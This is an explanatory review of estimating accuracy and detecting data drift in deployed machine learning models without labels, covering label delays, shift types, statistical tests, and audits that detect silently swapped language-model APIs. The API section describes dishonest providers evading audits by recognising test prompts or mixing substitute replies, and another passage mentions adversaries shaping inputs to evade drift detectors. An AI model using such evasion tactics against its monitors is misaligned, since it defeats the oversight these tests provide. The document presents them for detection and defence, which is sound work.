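# Estimating Accuracy and Detecting Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models Without Labels

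## Why deployed models must be checked without labels

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as card payments into fraudulent or genuine, or patients into at risk or not. Developers train it on past examples whose correct answers, called labels, they know, then test it on other labelled examples that they kept aside. If it gets 90% of those right, they report an accuracy of 90% and deploy it. The labels for the new inputs it then receives arrive late, cost money or never arrive. Without them, developers cannot directly measure whether the accuracy some months later is still 90% or has fallen to 70%. Monitoring without labels is the attempt to estimate the current accuracy from the model, old data with labels and new data without them. The old data come from the source distribution, on which the developers trained and tested the model, and the new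 data come from the deployment distribution, which is the data the model receives in use.

### How long labels take

Fraud labels arrive fastest when someone already suspects fraud. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time on a working system from a card's first fraudulent payment until the card was blocked. Investigators had blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days.

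Payments that raise no suspicion take far longer to label. According to the payment company Stripe's *How disputes work*, cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a payment, and longer for something like a concert ticket, because the period generally starts on the day of the event. The dispute itself can take two to three months. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels but does not measure it. This range is compatible with the ten days above because blocking a card confirms a fraud that somebody has spotted, whereas a payment that nobody disputes counts as genuine only after the dispute period ends. Some labels are also permanently missing or wrong, because cardholders overlook some frauds and demand some refunds for reasons other than fraud, according to *A Survey of Online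 Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020).

In credit, the delay depends on what the lender counts as a bad loan. The lender in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) counted a loan as bad if the borrower defaulted within nine months of opening the account. Scores built on credit bureau data predict whether a borrower will be 90 or more days overdue on a payment within the next 24 months, according to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017). Solozobov gives a delay of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, again without a measurement to support it.

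Under the nine-month rule, a borrower who defaults in the second month gets a label then, while one who keeps paying gets a label only at the end of the ninth. The first labels for any group of new borrowers are therefore all defaults, and an accuracy figure computed from them alone would be misleading. The same problem arises wherever the label "nothing happened" requires a wait. In *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, the researchers drew their healthy comparison group from women they could follow for at least two years after the mammogram.

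Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe this as censoring by the model's own decisions and warn that accuracy computed only on accepted cases can be biased. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* found that, among people with debt collections or adverse public records on file but no earlier credit account, only 18.8% built up enough repayment history in the next 24 months to count as good or bad payers. FICO, which sells credit scores, thinks it unlikely that this group resembled the rest, since lenders had probably picked them for their income or assets.

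The delay before labels arrive can vary widely within one hospital. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models for 18 to 24 months, during which the models and their decision thresholds stayed the same. Labels typically arrived after 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicted transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for one that predicted sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

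Even a short delay in receiving labels postpones the alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health care classifier whose performance gradually worsened, and monitored it with a detector that used labels. The detector fired soon after the decline began when labels were available instantly, and several steps later when they arrived a week late. It never fired when labels arrived a month late, but the simulation covered only about 34 days, which left little time for it to fire.

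### How the data can change

Take a hospital classifier that reads a patient's record on admission and predicts whether the patient will develop sepsis within twelve hours. Let X stand for the record and Y for the label, sepsis or no sepsis. The joint distribution of the two, the probability of meeting each record together with each label, factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

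The expression to the left of the second equals sign contains the frequency of each record and the risk of sepsis given that record. The expression to the right contains the overall frequency of sepsis and how records look in patients with and without it. In the hospital's test, 100 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The classifier flagged 72 of them and correctly cleared 828 of the other 900, so it was right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%.

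*Covariate shift* changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Suppose the hospital takes over the patients of a nearby clinic for the elderly. Records of older patients become more common, but a patient with a given record, age included, has the same risk as before. Accuracy can still fall if the classifier does worse on older patients. If it is right for 93% of patients under 65 and 83% of older ones, its accuracy is 90% when 30% of patients are older and 87% when 60% are. If an influx of younger patients instead reduces the older share to 10%, accuracy rises to 92%.

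*Label shift* changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). An outbreak in the town raises the share of admitted patients who develop sepsis from 10% to 30%, but the records of patients with sepsis look the same as before. The classifier still flags 72% of the patients with sepsis and clears 92% of the others, but its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 92% = 86%. Prati and de Faria track the two rates separately because a change in class frequencies changes accuracy but not the rates.

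*Concept shift* changes P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the input. Suppose doctors start giving antibiotics immediately to every patient the classifier flags, and this prevents half of the sepsis cases among them. The admission records and the classifier's outputs look the same as before, but 36 of every 1,000 patients no longer develop the sepsis that the classifier predicted, so 36 correct predictions become wrong. Measured accuracy drops to 86.4%, though the patients are better off. Kopanitsa notes that once a warning leads to earlier treatment, the later outcome is no longer an independent check on the warning. Concept shift can be undetectable in unlabelled data, and no method can identify a model's accuracy from such data without assumptions about what has changed.

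These definitions are idealised and overlap. By Bayes' rule, the outbreak multiplies every record's odds of sepsis by the same factor, here about 3.9, so label shift also changes P(Y|X). One can calculate that change from the new class frequencies, and writers who contrast concept shift with label shift usually use "concept shift" to mean a change in P(Y|X) that this calculation does not explain.

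A real case can involve more than one kind of drift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team noticed a gradual decline in blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The clinic was still running the tests but had adopted a new laboratory code that the training data did not contain. Faust and colleagues class this as covariate shift, but the change probably went beyond the strict definition. A record without a troponin result used to suggest that nobody had ordered the test. After the change, it could also mean that the result was recorded under the new code, so the same input no longer implied the same thing about the patient.

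Terminology varies among authors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, calls covariate shift "data drift" and concept shift "concept drift", and uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions.

### Changed inputs, current accuracy and tolerable accuracy

Whether the inputs have changed, how accurate the model is now, and whether its accuracy has fallen below a tolerance are separate questions. In practice an answer to one often passes for an answer to another. Naveed and colleagues report that drift in the data serves as a proxy for performance because labels are so often missing at runtime. The hospital example shows how far apart the answers can lie. If the hospital tolerates an error of up to 12%, and so an accuracy of 88% or more, the changes described above come out like this:

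| Change at the hospital | Inputs changed? | Accuracy now | Below 88%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young patients | Yes | 92% | No |
| More old patients | Yes | 87% | Yes |
| Outbreak of sepsis | Yes | 86% | Yes |
| Early antibiotics for flagged patients | No | 86.4% | Yes |

A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error above the stated tolerance. By that definition, the influx of young patients is harmless and the other changes are harmful. If the hospital had set its tolerance at 15% error, all of them would be harmless, so whether a shift is harmful depends on how much error the hospital accepts as well as on the data.

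The questions also require different data. A test for changed inputs needs unlabelled records from the source and from deployment. It does not need the model, though many monitors also run the test on the model's outputs. The Mayo Clinic platform compares each of the model's 126 input features over the past two weeks with the training data, and does the same for the predicted probabilities.

Estimating a model's current accuracy requires the model, its outputs on the unlabelled deployment data, and usually labelled source data, which show how the model's confidence, or its agreement with other models, relates to being right. Raising an alarm about lost accuracy also requires a tolerance and an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), however, presents a monitor, D3M, that uses no training data once deployment has begun. It checks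 for harmful shifts through disagreement between models, and is useful when a hospital may not share patient records with whoever runs the monitor.

### Calibration

Most classifiers output a confidence along with each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so we can estimate its accuracy without labels. But calibration depends on the data distribution as well as the model, and a model that was calibrated on the source data may not be calibrated in deployment.

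Calibration can also worsen while other measures still look good. In Kopanitsa's study, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.80 in validation and 0.79 in the first six months of use. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Over the same period the calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86, and it later fell to 0.69. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. So the model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its predicted risks had begun to drift. Calibration worsened in all four models in the study, but they all ran in a single organisation, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) makes the same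 distinction for lending, where a model can keep applicants in nearly the same order while their actual probabilities of default change.

### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm occurs when a monitor raises an alarm although nothing it is meant to detect has happened, and a missed detection occurs when such an event happens but the monitor raises no alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week on independent data, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

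Whether an alarm is false depends on the monitor's purpose. An alarm about the influx of young patients is correct if the monitor is meant to detect changed inputs, but false if it is meant to detect lost accuracy. Prati and de Faria call alarms spurious if a change in class frequencies sets them off while the classifier's decision boundary is intact. A hospital that cares about overall accuracy could reasonably want such an alarm, because its accuracy fell by four points during the outbreak.

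Missed detections are harder to notice because no alert prompts anyone to look. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

### Operational profiles and reliability claims

An operational profile is the relative frequency of the conditions and inputs that a system meets in use. For the hospital, this is the mix of ages, illnesses and wards. A reliability claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system's probability of failure stays below a given figure under a stated operational profile. The hospital might claim that its classifier errs on fewer than 12% of admissions when 70% of the patients are under 65.

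The claim includes the patient profile, so once older patients make up 60% of admissions, the original test no longer supports the claim for the hospital as it now is, even if the classifier still does well. Concept shift also undermines the claim, because the probability of failure can change while the mix of patients stays the same. Kopanitsa makes a similar point by calling validation a "conditional snapshot", tied to the workflow and record-keeping of its time. Deciding whether a claim still holds requires revalidation, meaning renewed testing or analysis. Apart from meeting any regulatory duty, the practical use of a monitor is to prompt that work before the late labels arrive.

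## Statistical tests for changed inputs

The simplest monitors compare recent inputs with old ones and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The hospital from the previous section could take 1,000 records from the period in which it tested its sepsis classifier and 1,000 from the past month, then run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that p(x) = q(x), where p is the source distribution of the inputs and q is the deployment distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the hospital concludes that its inputs have changed.

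Before running the test, the hospital must choose which records to compare and how to turn each one into numbers. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) divides the process into four stages: select a window of recent data, summarise each input, compute a test statistic, and compare it with a threshold. A monitor that tests many features must also correct the threshold for the number of features.

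### Choosing the two samples

The old data form the reference sample. If the monitor tests the classifier's outputs, the reference should contain only examples that the classifier did not train on. Classifiers are usually more confident about their training examples, so the test would detect a difference even if the inputs had not changed.

The reference can stay fixed or trail the deployment window. A moving reference, such as last week's data when testing this week's, suits sudden changes but can miss a slow one because every week resembles the one before. A fixed reference shows the total change from the source data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes the reference so that it cannot drift with the data.

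A short window reacts sooner than a long one but holds fewer points, so only larger changes can be distinguished from chance variation. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that sampling frequency can also determine whether a sample contains drift, even when the source and period are the same. For example, hourly samples would reveal a day-and-night cycle that daily samples taken at noon would miss.

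Some differences between the samples are expected. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of an animal photo classifier trained on pictures from both day and night. Any batch from a single night differs from that reference, so a strict test would raise an alarm every night. They suggest giving the monitor the context, such as the time of day, and counting only differences that the context does not explain. As a cruder alternative, the hospital could make every window cover whole weeks.

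### Reducing each input to a few numbers

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and two-sample tests lose power when data have that many dimensions, meaning they become less likely to detect a real change. Most monitors therefore reduce each input to fewer numbers first. Principal component analysis keeps the few directions in which the source data vary most, and a random projection keeps randomly chosen ones. An autoencoder is a neural network whose narrow middle layer gives a short code for each input. A monitor can also use the deployed classifier's outputs or its embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the network uses internally to represent each input.

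Any such reduction maps many different inputs to the same numbers, so the test cannot detect some changes. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a trade-off in which keeping more dimensions preserves more of what might change, while keeping fewer makes distances more meaningful and tests more powerful.

### Testing one number at a time

For a numerical feature such as age, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_p(x) be the share of the reference sample with values up to x, and F_q(x) the same share in the deployment window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

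D = max over x of |F_p(x) − F_q(x)|

If 70% of the reference patients are under 65 and only 40% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. The test needs values with a natural order but assumes no particular shape for their distribution. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends it as a general-purpose test for moderate sample sizes. The test is weak at the extremes, where both curves are close to 0 or 1. If the share of patients with a dangerously high lactate level doubles from 1% to 2%, D may rise by only 0.01.

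Categories without an order, such as the ward or the classifier's answer, call for the chi-squared test. Draw up a table with one row for each sample and one column for each category, and compute

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

over all its cells, where O is the observed count and E the count we would expect if both samples had the same proportions. With C categories and no change, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. In the hospital's outbreak of sepsis, the number of patients flagged per 1,000 rises from 144 to 272. That gives an X² of about 50, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for two categories. But the test cannot detect movement within a category. If the predicted risk of every flagged patient rose from 60% to 90%, the count of flags would stay the same.

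Banks mostly use the population stability index, or PSI. They sort a feature or a credit score into k groups and compute

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j / p_j)

where p_j and q_j are the shares of group j in the reference sample and the deployment window. A customary rule raises an alarm at 0.2. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a variant in which values below 0.1 mean no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more mean a substantial one. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that practitioners use such benchmarks without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed detections.

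Those rates depend heavily on sample size. When nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m), for samples of n and m points, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten groups and 100 records per sample, PSI therefore exceeds 0.2 by chance about 35% of the time. With 1,000 records per sample, it almost never does, but the fixed threshold then misses real changes. In the outbreak, the PSI of the classifier's flags is only 0.10, although accuracy falls by four points. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports the same pattern in credit models, where following the usual rule leads to rebuilding models too often with small samples and not often enough with large ones. PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in only one sample, and its value depends on how the bank draws the groups.

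### Many features and large samples

If the hospital tests 50 features at the 5% level each, false alarms accumulate as they do when it repeats one test every week. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the hospital would test each feature at 0.05/50 = 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, no matter how the features depend on one another, but it misses more real changes.

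For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with large samples, the threshold at significance level α is approximately

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

which gives these values of D for an overall false alarm rate of 5%:

| Points per sample | One feature | 50 features, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 38% and this is the largest gap between the age curves, so D = 0.08. With 1,000 records per sample, the change would be significant if age were the only feature the hospital tested, but not if it were one of 50. With 100,000 records per sample, a rise from 30% to 31% would be significant whether the hospital tested one feature or 50, though it lowers the classifier's accuracy only from 90% to 89.9%. With 50 records per sample, the threshold for a single feature is about 0.27, so a gap of 0.25 would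 not be significant.

Significance thus depends on the sample size as well as on the size of the change. A small p-value is evidence that some change is real, and gives no measure of how large it is. Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Their Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%. That figure treats the old proportions as exact, and allowing for sampling error in both samples raises it to about 2.5%, which is still significant. They propose an effect size that does not grow with the sample. For each group it is

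|q_j − p_j| / √(p_j(1 − p_j))

averaged with the old shares as weights. It comes to 0.01 here, against the 0.1 that they suggest as a threshold for practical importance. Such a measure needs a judgement about how much change matters, and the data alone cannot supply one. Whether a change of a given size means lost accuracy is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.

### Testing many numbers together

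Feature-by-feature tests cannot detect a change that lies only in how features combine. Fever and low blood pressure could each stay exactly as common as before but start to occur in the same patients, and every single-feature test would find nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole inputs. It requires a kernel k, a function that is large for similar inputs and small for dissimilar ones. A common choice is k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar. Then

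MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from the source distribution and z and z′ from the deployment distribution. The value is high if inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than inputs from the other one. With a suitable kernel, including the one above, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

A permutation test turns the MMD² estimate into a p-value. It pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD² at least as large as the original. If the inputs have not changed, it should not matter which sample a record came from, so the original value should look like the shuffled ones. This reasoning fails if the records depend on each other, as when one patient appears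 several times in the same window.

MMD can in principle detect any difference, but a finite sample limits what it detects in practice. It misses real differences if σ is so small that no two inputs count as similar, or so large that all of them do. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the sample size.

The classifier two-sample test does not require choosing a kernel by hand. In the procedure described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the tester labels the source inputs 0 and the deployment inputs 1, shuffles them, trains a new classifier on one part to predict the labels, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test points. With 1,000 inputs per sample and half of the combined data kept for testing, n is 1,000, and an accuracy above about 52.6%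 is significant at the 5% level.

A real change still goes undetected if the new classifier fails to learn it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two further weaknesses. Training takes data that the test could have used, which is a problem when samples are small, and counting right and wrong answers discards information about how clearly the samples differ. However, the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigned to deployment often show what has changed.

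### "Failing Loudly"

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, made the comparison that most later work starts from. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects). They added random noise, rotated, shifted and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, combined such changes, and made small adversarial changes to pixels, designed to mislead a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and noise and image changes came in three strengths. They then tested between 10 and 10,000 altered images against unaltered ones at the 5% significance level, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

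They tested the raw pixels and versions of each image reduced to 32 numbers by principal component analysis, a random projection, or a trained or untrained autoencoder. They also tested the deployed classifier's "soft" output, the probability it gives each of the ten classes, and its "hard" output, the single class it picks. They ran either a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or MMD on all the numbers together when a representation had several numbers. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that some of these combinations detected. They did not run MMD on more than 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

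| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen class, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
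| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier's probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

Testing each of the classifier's probabilities separately with a simple test worked best overall, but it missed 30% of the shifts at 1,000 images. Detection varied widely by kind of shift. At that sample size, the method detected 87% of the cases with strong noise, 40% of those with a class removed, and 10% of those with weak noise. When an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 54% of the shifts. The averages depend on the mix of alterations that Rabanser and colleagues chose, and nearly all of the evidence comes from two image collections and one type of network.

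The tests also detected a difference already present between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposedly a random split. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this difference did not harm the classifier.

### Why the classifier's outputs did so well

The idea of testing a classifier's outputs, called black-box shift detection, comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They proved that it suffices under label shift. Since the inputs within each class then look the same as before, the classifier's hit rates within each class also stay the same, and

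q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

summed over the classes y, where ŷ is the classifier's answer. The hospital's classifier flags 72% of patients with sepsis and 8% of the others. If s is the share of patients with sepsis, it flags a share of 0.72s + 0.08(1 − s), which is 14.4% when s is 10% and 27.2% when s is 30%. Any change in s changes the share of flags, and the hospital can also calculate backwards from 27.2% to 30%.

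With more than two classes, the proof requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. No class's pattern of answers can then be a mixture of the other classes' patterns. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as this holds, although a better one makes the test more powerful. A classifier that flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate would not work for this test.

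Most of the alterations in *Failing Loudly* were not label shift, so the proof does not explain why they were detected. Part of the reason the classifier's probabilities worked well is probably that they require fewer tests. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.5% with ten probabilities, but below 0.0064% with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Training has also made the probabilities sensitive to the features that distinguish classes, which noise or rotation tends to disturb. The probabilities can change well before the chosen class does, which would explain why the hard outputs did worse. However, the advantage of the probabilities depends on the test used, since the untrained autoencoder did better under MMD.

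This specialisation is also a weakness. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that a classifier's outputs leave out information that did not help separate the classes in the source data, even if that information becomes relevant later.

### What work of 2025 and 2026 has changed

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels and random projections and for MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average. They did not repeat the tests on classifier outputs, so they did not test the original paper's best-known result.

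Pullu and colleagues also ran the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm at every position, with or without an injected change. They trace the failure to columns that behaved like record numbers, combined with taking the first rows of each block instead of random ones. Two blocks of consecutive record numbers hardly overlap, so D was always close to its maximum. The table's size doesn't explain the alarms, because the test used only 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 recent ones. A team can avoid this failure by dropping such columns and sampling at random.

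A faster approximation of MMD did much better on the same table. With the stronger injected changes, it raised an alarm at 80.4% of the affected positions and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. However, these results are little evidence of how well it would work without labels. The injection changed only an artificial label column, which the test used, so a test on the inputs alone could not have detected the change.

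Newer monitors often test a network's embeddings instead of pixels or a few output probabilities. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores and MMD on its embeddings, which can change even when the scores do not. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) uses sliding windows of 200 embeddings and includes an adversary who shapes the inputs to evade detection by the defender's statistics. Rabanser and colleagues had explicitly excluded such worst-case attacks.

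*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares different monitoring libraries' implementations of the same statistical tests on satellite images, since implementation can affect both detection and speed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inject known changes into seven real data sets to compare 14 detectors, many of which need labels. They first shuffle the data to remove any existing drift, which also removes the seasonal and daily cycles that cause many false alarms in practice.

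### Detecting a replaced language model

Many companies use a language model that runs on a provider's server. The provider may replace the model with a cheaper one, or compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, without telling anyone. Earlier test results then no longer apply, even if the company's inputs have not changed. Two-sample tests can reveal such a change if the tester keeps the prompts fixed and compares the outputs.

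In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use MMD to compare a provider's replies with a trusted copy's replies to the same prompts. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word). With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular providers) that served Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed in distribution from those of the published model.

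*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test for continuous monitoring. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities that some providers return for the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process different requests together, so the test averages each token's log probability over repeated requests. It then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods and computes a p-value by permutation. It distinguished 290 deliberately altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

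Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of them. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also relies on the first output token, but treats the provider as a black box.

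*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers two ways a dishonest provider can make detection harder: recognising test prompts and answering them with the genuine model, or randomly mixing replies from the genuine and substitute models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with a test whose prompts look like ordinary traffic. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test obtains one reply per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It ranks each provider reply among the local replies by probability under the local copy, then checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

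A test of strict equality also raises false alarms about honest providers, because they choose their own settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, and these settings change the distribution of replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the MMD and rank tests to tolerate a range of such settings. With 200 requests, neither adapted test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of them with a substitute model.

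*API-TAIL* instead proposes measuring how surprising each reply is under the advertised model. The method adjusts one temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to account for whatever affects all replies alike, and then counts the replies that are still highly surprising. It raises an alarm only if there are more of these than the advertised model produces under any of the tolerated settings. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, power was zero even with 400 requests.

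## Whether detected drift means lost accuracy

A significant two-sample test is evidence that the inputs have changed. Whether the model has become less accurate depends on which inputs have become more common and how often the model gets them wrong. Under covariate shift, the change in the error rate is

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) e(x)

summed over all inputs x. Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the source and deployment distributions, and e(x) is the probability that the model is wrong about x. With error rates of 17% for older patients and 7% for younger ones, the hospital's influx of older patients adds 0.3 × (17% − 7%) = 3 points, as before. A test on the inputs measures the gap between p and q but does not use e, so it cannot tell whether the new mix of patients is harder or easier for the classifier.

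### Four combinations of drift and harm

| | Accuracy holds or rises | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A feature that the model ignores changes, or easier inputs become more common | A feature that the model relies on changes, or harder inputs become more common |
| No alarm | Nothing relevant changes | A rare kind of input on which the model fails becomes slightly more common, or the correct answers change |

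In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) produced harmful and harmless drift in the same data. They ranked the features of six data sets by how informative each was about the correct answer. From the midpoint of each data set, they swapped values among a quarter of the features in the records of one class. When they swapped the most informative features of a census data set, a classifier's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 58.6%. When they swapped the least informative ones, accuracy was 85.4%. A detector that compared only feature distributions raised alarms in both cases on all six data sets. The paper also illustrates how the same drift can leave one classifier unharmed and ruin another that learned from different features.

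Accuracy can even rise after a detected shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 14 shifts on pretrained classifiers for tabular data. In one of them, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet an MMD test raised an alarm every time. The test also raised an alarm every time on four of the six other shifts they counted as benign. They explain that the loss of accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas an input monitor reacts to movement anywhere. Some of these alarms are only arguably false, because "benign" included any drop of up to 4.8 points, a limit based on sampling error rather than on what a user would tolerate.

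A drift test can miss a loss of accuracy when a rare kind of input becomes slightly more common. Suppose the sepsis classifier is wrong about 90% of dialysis patients and 9.2% of everyone else, and that dialysis shows up in the records only as a high level of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. If these patients go from 1% to 4% of admissions, accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6%, below the hospital's limit of 88%. The gap between the old and new creatinine curves is at most 0.03, about half of what a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs to detect drift with 1,000 records per sample. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about filters for toxic text, where an overall drift measure can hide changes in a subgroup or a high-risk region. Under concept shift, as with the early antibiotics, accuracy can fall without any change in the inputs. Conversely, a new format for a billing code that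 the classifier ignores could set off an alarm immediately.

### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a change in inputs that radiologists could see. They collected 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016 to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. From March 2020, because of COVID-19, hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

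The study compared three detectors, all using MMD. One applied it to 512 numbers from an autoencoder, another to the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third to both together. To follow the pandemic, Kore and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, with a 30-day gap between them. They lengthened the periods when the hospitals had taken too few X-rays. The combined detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Over the same months, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

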